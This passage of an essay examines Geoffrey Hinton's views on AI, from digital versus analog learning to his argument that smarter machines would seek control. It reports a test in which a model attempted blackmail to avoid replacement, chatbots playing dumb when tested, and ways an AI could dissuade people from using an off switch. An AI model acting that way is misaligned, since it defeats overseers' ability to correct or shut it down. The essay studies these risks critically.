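Hinton answers this by comparing what brains and chatbots know with the number of connections they have. In a television interview reported in Hogg's *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’* (2023), he said that a person has about 100 trillion connections and the biggest chatbots have 1 trillion. Yet he said in May 2023 that the models know a thousand times as much as a human, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. If both claims were right, each connection in a chatbot would hold 100,000 times as much knowledge as one in a brain, which would suggest that backpropagation is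 much better than the brain's method at packing knowledge into connections.

One objection to comparing synapses with weights is that a synapse, the junction between two neurons, changes on several timescales and has effects that depend on timing and chemistry, while a weight is a single number. This objection alone makes the brain look even less efficient, because a synapse that can do more than a weight should also be able to store more. The "thousand times" figure is the weaker part of the comparison. Hinton seems to be thinking of facts that people write down, and nobody has a common measure for those facts and skills such as walking across a crowded room. Much of the brain's wiring serves sight, movement and the running of the body, which a test of factual knowledge would not measure.

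A second objection is that people learn from far fewer examples than language models do. By the age of 13 a child has heard about 100 million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on more than 15 trillion word fragments, about 150,000 times as many. Hinton largely accepts this. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with Mounk after Hinton's Nobel Prize, he said that people live for only about two billion seconds. That leaves some 50,000 connections for every second of life. A brain therefore has more than enough connections for its limited experience, while a large language model has to fit trillions of examples into about a trillion connections. He concluded that the two "are solving somewhat different problems", and that the brain might have another way of getting gradients that lets it learn faster.

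This concession considerably weakens the argument from the number of connections. A brain with connections to spare does not need to store many facts per connection, so storing few is poor evidence that its learning method is worse. Hinton's argument still holds for the total amount a system can learn, where sharing between copies matters most, but it does not show that a digital model learns more from each example. He expects the shortage of data to matter less as models generate their own, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did by playing against itself.

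### Energy

Digital training also uses far more energy than a brain. In May 2023 Hinton told Lazarus that AI "still uses hugely more power". David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours; later models have needed much more. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or about 5.3 megawatt-hours over 30 years, so training GPT-3 used as much energy as about 245 brains use in that time.

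That is a lot of energy for one learner but not for many, because every copy of GPT-3 can use the result of the same training run, while each new person has to start again. Energy is a strong argument against putting a digital chip in every toaster, where the energy used to run it matters, but a much weaker one against training a single large model for millions of users. *Frontiers of AI*, a set of notes on a talk Hinton gave in Toronto in 2025, records his conclusion that digital computation is preferable if energy is available.

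In 2023 Hinton suggested that analog machines might be safer because each would be different and they could not pool everything they learned. But anyone who chose them for that reason would give up the sharing that makes digital systems attractive, and competitors might not. Safety testing would also be harder, because a good result for one machine might not hold for the next.

### Analog hardware in 2025 and 2026

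The toaster now looks less dependent on new hardware than it did in 2022. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, a 2024 language model with 3.8 billion weights, runs on an ordinary iPhone and scored 69% on a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 44% for GPT-3. A phone chip costs far more than $2, but much smaller models have closed a good part of the gap that Hinton thought would take a new kind of computer to close.

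Engineers have meanwhile worked on analog computing that does not tie a model's weights to one chip. In 2025 the American company EnCharge AI announced a laptop chip that does its multiplications inside the memory. The company says the chip performs more than 200 trillion operations a second on about 8 watts. It relies on components that manufacturers can make very precisely, so that the same weights will work on every chip. The same year, IBM researchers adapted Phi-3-mini and another small model to tolerate the noise of analog chips in general, which also avoids training each chip separately. The LessWrong post's author had commented that computing inside the memory would be enough to get the benefits Hinton imagined. The leading language models still train and run on digital chips.

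The closest thing on the market to a grown computer is the CL1, which the Australian company Cortical Labs launched in March 2025 at about $35,000. Human neurons grow on its chip, which can stimulate them and record their activity. The company says it can keep the neurons alive for up to six months.

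## What Hinton expected and feared in 2022, and what changed

Listeners' questions on The Robot Brains Podcast's list of 8 June 2022 included whether Hinton was concerned about AI becoming too successful, what comes next in AI, how conscious today's neural networks are, and how important having a body is for intelligence. There is no public transcript of his answers, so the best guide to his views at the time is what he said elsewhere, above all to Theory and Practice eight weeks earlier.

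Hinton said on the podcast that he was very wary of predicting more than about five years ahead. Deep learning had hit no roadblocks, and networks still worked better as they got bigger. But he wanted new ideas on the scale of the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, and he expected almost everyone to work on making those models very slightly better instead. His own candidate was fast weights. In the sentence "John dislikes Bill because he was rude to Mary", the words "he was rude to Mary" are themselves a sentence. A network that uses the same units for both sentences has to store the unfinished outer one somewhere while it processes the inner one, and fast weights could hold it. Hinton's first talk, in 1973, was on this idea.

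Listeners also asked what PhD students should work on. In *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), a book of interviews with AI researchers, Hinton advises people who suspect that everyone else is doing something wrong to follow that intuition, although they are quite likely to be mistaken. He traces his own confidence to being an atheist at a Christian school from the age of about seven, which got him used to thinking that everybody else was wrong. On mania and genius, he told Theory and Practice that he is "mildly manic depressive", has ideas in the manic phases and tears them down in the depressive ones. This is one scientist's account of how he works, and little can be concluded from it about genius in general.

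### Misuse, intelligence and control before 2023

AI could become "too successful" in three ways. People could misuse it, machines could become more intelligent than people, or people could lose control of the machines. These are separate worries. A police state can misuse a face-recognition program that has no general intelligence, and a machine more intelligent than any person might still do what people tell it to.

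Hinton took misuse seriously long before 2022. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a conversation he had at the Royal Society in London with Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had drawn wide attention to the problem of controlling AI. Hinton said he thought political systems would use AI to terrorize people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Three years later he told Ford that countries should treat weapons that kill without a person's decision like chemical weapons, and that he worried about AI being used to manipulate voters.

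He also accepted that machines might match or surpass people, but not soon. He told Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". When Ford asked him how long it would be before a machine could hold a two-hour, wide-ranging conversation as well as a person, he said between 10 and 100 years, with a very small chance of it happening before the end of the next decade. He thought reasoning would come late. He expected communities of systems that share what they learn, rather than the single all-purpose robot that others imagined.

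The New Yorker article contains the main premise of his later warnings about control. When the reporter asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton said this was like asking whether a child can control his parents. A baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring", he said, but less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

He did not see the threat as urgent. He told Ford that people should worry instead about nuclear war and a lethal virus made by a disgruntled graduate student, which he considered much bigger threats to humanity than AI. In The Diary Of A CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), he says some forms of misuse were always obvious to him, but that he was slow to recognise the danger of machines becoming smarter than people. His remark to Lazarus that he had "always kind of ignored" the existential threat fits the record better,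 since he could already state the problem clearly in 2015.

### The turn in 2023

The first public sign of a change came while Hinton was still at Google. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* transcribes part of an interview that the American broadcaster CBS published on 25 March 2023. Hinton said that until quite recently he had thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away. Now he thought it might be 20 years or less, and he would not completely rule out five. Asked about the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he said only that it was "not inconceivable". He had just been talking about what Vladimir Putin would do with autonomous weapons, so his answer mixes misuse with loss of control.

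On 1 May *The New York Times* reported that he had resigned. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* quotes his recollection that machines smarter than people had seemed "30 to 50 years or even longer away". That is a little later than the range he had given CBS, and neither range fits well with what he said in April 2022. When he was asked then whether the field was on the cusp of artificial intelligence, he said he always believed "we're gonna get there in about five years". One of the hosts pointed out that it is always five years away, and Hinton replied that this time five years was all he had. The remark is partly a joke and he did not define "there", but it suggests that his expectations in 2022 were less settled than he later remembered.

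The newspaper implied that Hinton had left Google to criticise it. He corrected this the same day, saying he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* includes his statement.

Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* reports the two main reasons he gave for changing his mind. One was that digital copies can share what they learn so efficiently. The other was that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny, which he told Lazarus had "shocked" him. In one of Google's examples, the company hires an eloquent whale for its AI chip team, and the whale shows the team how to communicate between two pods. PaLM explained that "pod" means both a group of whales and a group of those chips.

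Google, where Hinton worked, had published that example in April 2022, about two months before the episodes with Abbeel came out. So the jokes alone can hardly explain why he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, as he put it in a remark that Fortune (2023) reprints. The comparison between digital and analog learning is a better explanation, perhaps because it changed what he thought a model like PaLM implied.

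In the interviews that followed, he separated the risks. He told PBS about fake news, polarization, lost jobs and the danger that only the rich would gain, but said many others were already discussing those. He wanted to talk instead about superintelligent AI taking control from people, which he had no plan for preventing. MIT Sloan reports his view that it might be rational to stop developing AI but naive to expect that to happen, because companies and countries compete. He had not signed that spring's open letter calling for a six-month pause.

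He returned to Abbeel's podcast on 10 May. According to the description of The Robot Brains Podcast's *Geoff Hinton Returns* (2023), they talked for 57 minutes about why he had resigned, how AI compares with people in intelligence, what regulation could do, merging human and machine minds, and his own plans. This episode has no open transcript either. The nearest evidence of his views is from the day before, when Amanpour and Company's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023) introduced him as believing the threat might be even more urgent than climate change.

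At the end of the month he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The statement put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, the two dangers he had told Ford were much bigger.

### The argument about control

Hinton's case for expecting machines to take control has three premises:

1. A capable system that has a goal will work out subgoals that help it get there.
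2. Having more control helps with almost any goal, so it is a likely subgoal.
3. A less intelligent party rarely controls a much more intelligent one.

The first two are not original to him. Bostrom had written about "instrumental goals", such as gathering resources and avoiding being turned off, which would be useful to a machine whatever its ultimate goal.

Hinton illustrates the first premise in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025). A system that has to get from Britain to North America can derive the goal of getting to an airport. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, would object to describing a language model this way. She and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text learns how words go together but has no access to what they mean. If so, it doesn't understand what an airport is or want to reach one.

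Hinton replies that Bender, like Noam Chomsky, has the wrong theory of understanding. In his account, each word activates a large set of features, and the features of neighbouring words adjust until they all fit together. His example is the sentence "She scrummed him with the frying pan". Nobody has seen the verb before, but most people immediately take it to mean something like hitting, because the other words suggest that meaning. Hinton says chatbots do the same. This may not satisfy Bender, who says that fitting words to other words is not enough for understanding. But the first premise doesn't depend on whether chatbots understand, because a program that breaks a task into steps and carries them out has subgoals in the sense that matters here.

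Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, disputes the second premise. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals, and that a machine could be very intelligent without any such drive. Hinton replies that a machine without this drive would still seek control if it noticed that control was useful. He adds that if AI systems ever competed for computing power, the ones that grabbed the most would win, and they would evolve the drive to dominate.

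This answers LeCun's point about instinct, but it doesn't show that every capable system would seek control. Control is also hard to get, and a program that books flights would gain almost nothing from running the airport. The premise is much stronger for systems with broad, long-term goals than for ones with narrow tasks and firm limits, and a lot depends on whether developers can make those limits hold.

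As evidence that they may not, Hinton told One Decision about an AI that learned from an engineer's emails that he was having an affair and was about to replace it, and then thought of blackmailing him. Anthropic ran this test on its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and in one version the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. Hinton did not mention that the company and the engineer were fictional, or that Anthropic had designed the situation to leave the model little choice but to blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. The test shows that a model can choose harmful means to avoid being shut down, but not how often one would do so in ordinary use.

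On the third premise, Hinton said in May 2023 that he didn't know of any examples of more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent ones, according to The Decoder (2023). By 2026 he was putting this as a challenge, quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*: "Name one case where a smarter thing has been controlled by a ..." LeCun answers that politicians and managers direct people cleverer than themselves every day, and he expects AI systems to be like a very capable staff. Hinton usually limits his claim to large gaps in intelligence, though, and the gap between a minister and an adviser is small.

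Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has suggested a big button that turns everything off. Hinton calls this the obvious, sensible idea but sees two problems. A more intelligent AI could talk the people in charge of the button out of pressing it, much as Donald Trump got a crowd to invade the Capitol without going there himself. The AI might also interfere with whatever the button is connected to, especially if it was already allocating work to data centres.

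Both problems are real, though they depend on the AI already wanting to stay on and having been given a lot of access. The historical record also supports Hinton's argument less than he suggests. Nearly all the cases of a large gap involve people and other animals, and no animal designed people or could inspect them before releasing them. That gives some hope, but people can't yet inspect large neural networks very well.

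### Machines that care about people

Since Hinton expects machines to be able to take over, he has increasingly put his hopes in making them not want to. He told One Decision in July 2025 that the only hope was to develop a superintelligent AI that is benevolent. He compared people today to the owner of a cute tiger cub, who needs to be sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. Developers can't write benevolence into the program, because they write only the code for how a network learns. The rest comes from the data, and Hinton thinks it matters that chatbots learn from everything on the web, including the diaries of serial killers. He draws a comparison with raising a child, where he says the most important thing is to model good behaviour.

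The next month, at a conference in Las Vegas, he suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts. A mother is more intelligent than her baby, but the baby gets much of what it wants because she cares about it. This was the exception he had mentioned in 2015. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, disagreed with the framing and said AI should preserve people's dignity and agency. Her objection has force, because under Hinton's proposal people give up control and depend on the machines' goodwill, though he would probably reply that they won't have a choice.

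Hinton admits that nobody knows how to build such an instinct. But he thinks countries could work on it together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to avoid nuclear war, because no government wants AI to take over. He has since become slightly more optimistic about designing systems that care about people, or oracles that only answer questions. Bostrom was less sure about oracles in 2015, since answering a hard question might involve something that behaves like an agent.

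### Odds and dates

The notes for The Diary Of A CEO advertise a "real 20% chance" that AI leads to human extinction. Hinton more often says 10–20%, which isn't based on any calculation. In 2024 he said his own impression was above 50%, but he gave a lower figure because other experts thought the risk was smaller. The year before, he had criticised LeCun for not allowing for other experts' views in this way. The number is best read as a rough blend of expert opinion.

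His dates have moved much more than his reasons for worry, as the following table shows.

| When he said it | Forecast | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | AI "no sooner than 2070" | 2070 or later |
| 2018 | A two-hour conversation as good as a person's in 10 to 100 years | 2028–2118 |
| April 2022 | "About five years", partly as a joke | 2027 |
| March 2023 | General-purpose AI in 20 years or less | by 2043 |
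| May 2023 | AI more intelligent than people in 5 to 20 years | 2028–2043 |
| August 2025 | General AI in 5 to 20 years | 2030–2045 |

The targets differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the forecasts from before 2022 already look too slow. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then say which was which. The participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. These conversations were much shorter than the one Ford asked about, but the result came only seven years after he asked.

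Hinton's prediction about reasoning was further off. He had told Ford it would take neural networks "quite a long time". In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by solving five of the six problems. AI systems now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Hinton was right, though, that progress would be uneven, with networks far ahead of people at some things and still behind at others.

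He has also overestimated AI's impact. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would read scans better than they could within five years. He now says he was wrong, partly because he didn't understand everything radiologists do and partly because people want more health care when it gets cheaper. But in a June 2026 interview for Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, he said that AI had advanced faster than he anticipated and that superintelligence might arrive sooner than many people expect.

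### Consciousness and bodies

The listeners' question about consciousness was topical. In February 2022 Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student and OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on Twitter that the large networks of the time might be "slightly conscious". Three days after the question-and-answer episode, *The Washington Post* reported that the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, whom the company later fired, believed one of its chatbots was sentient.

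Hinton already had a theory that left room for conscious machines. He told Theory and Practice that there is nothing "spooky" about mental states. People can't usefully tell each other which of their neurons are active, so they describe something in the world that would normally cause the same activity. Someone who reports seeing pink elephants is saying, roughly, that their brain is in the state that real pink elephants would produce. People describe feelings by what those feelings might cause, so being angry is much the same as feeling like hitting somebody. Hinton didn't apply this theory to computers in that interview, but it doesn't require a brain made of cells.

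By 2025 he was applying it to chatbots. He asked One Decision's hosts to imagine one with a camera and a robot arm that can point at objects. Someone secretly puts a prism in front of the camera, and the chatbot points to one side of an object that is straight ahead. When it learns about the prism, it says the object was straight ahead but it had the subjective experience of seeing it off to one side. Hinton says the chatbot is using the words exactly as people do, and so really had the experience.

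That follows if his theory is right, but most critics would dispute the theory. They can agree that the chatbot formed a false picture of the world and described that picture correctly, and still ask whether it felt like anything to be the chatbot. They think this is the whole question, while Hinton regards it as a confusion.

He went further in the Big Technology interview, saying of today's models, "I believe they're already conscious." His evidence was that chatbots sometimes notice they are being tested and play dumb. Researchers then write that the chatbot was "aware" of the test, and he argued that in ordinary speech being aware means being conscious. This is one of his weaker arguments, because the researchers' choice of word can't settle whether a model feels anything. A spam filter detects spam, and nobody concludes that it has experiences, though recognising a test is far more sophisticated.

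The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has compared believing that a language model is conscious to believing that a convincing deepfake is real. He argues that what the details prove depends on how they were produced, however good they are. The philosopher Jonathan Birch makes a related point he calls the gaming problem. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people describe their feelings, so they would produce the same descriptions whether or not they had feelings. This makes the chatbot's report about the prism weaker evidence that it has experiences, but Birch doesn't claim this shows it has none.

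Hinton thinks a body helps but isn't essential. In a 2024 interview with Joel Hellermark, founder of the AI company Sana, he said that a model can learn a great deal from language alone, but would understand objects better, and need less text, if it could also see them and pick them up. He treats emotions similarly. He told One Decision that a robot would not go red with embarrassment unless someone built it to, but it could still find a situation unpleasant and avoid it in future. An observer could check whether the robot avoids the situation, but it is harder to establish that the robot finds it unpleasant, which Hinton's example assumes.
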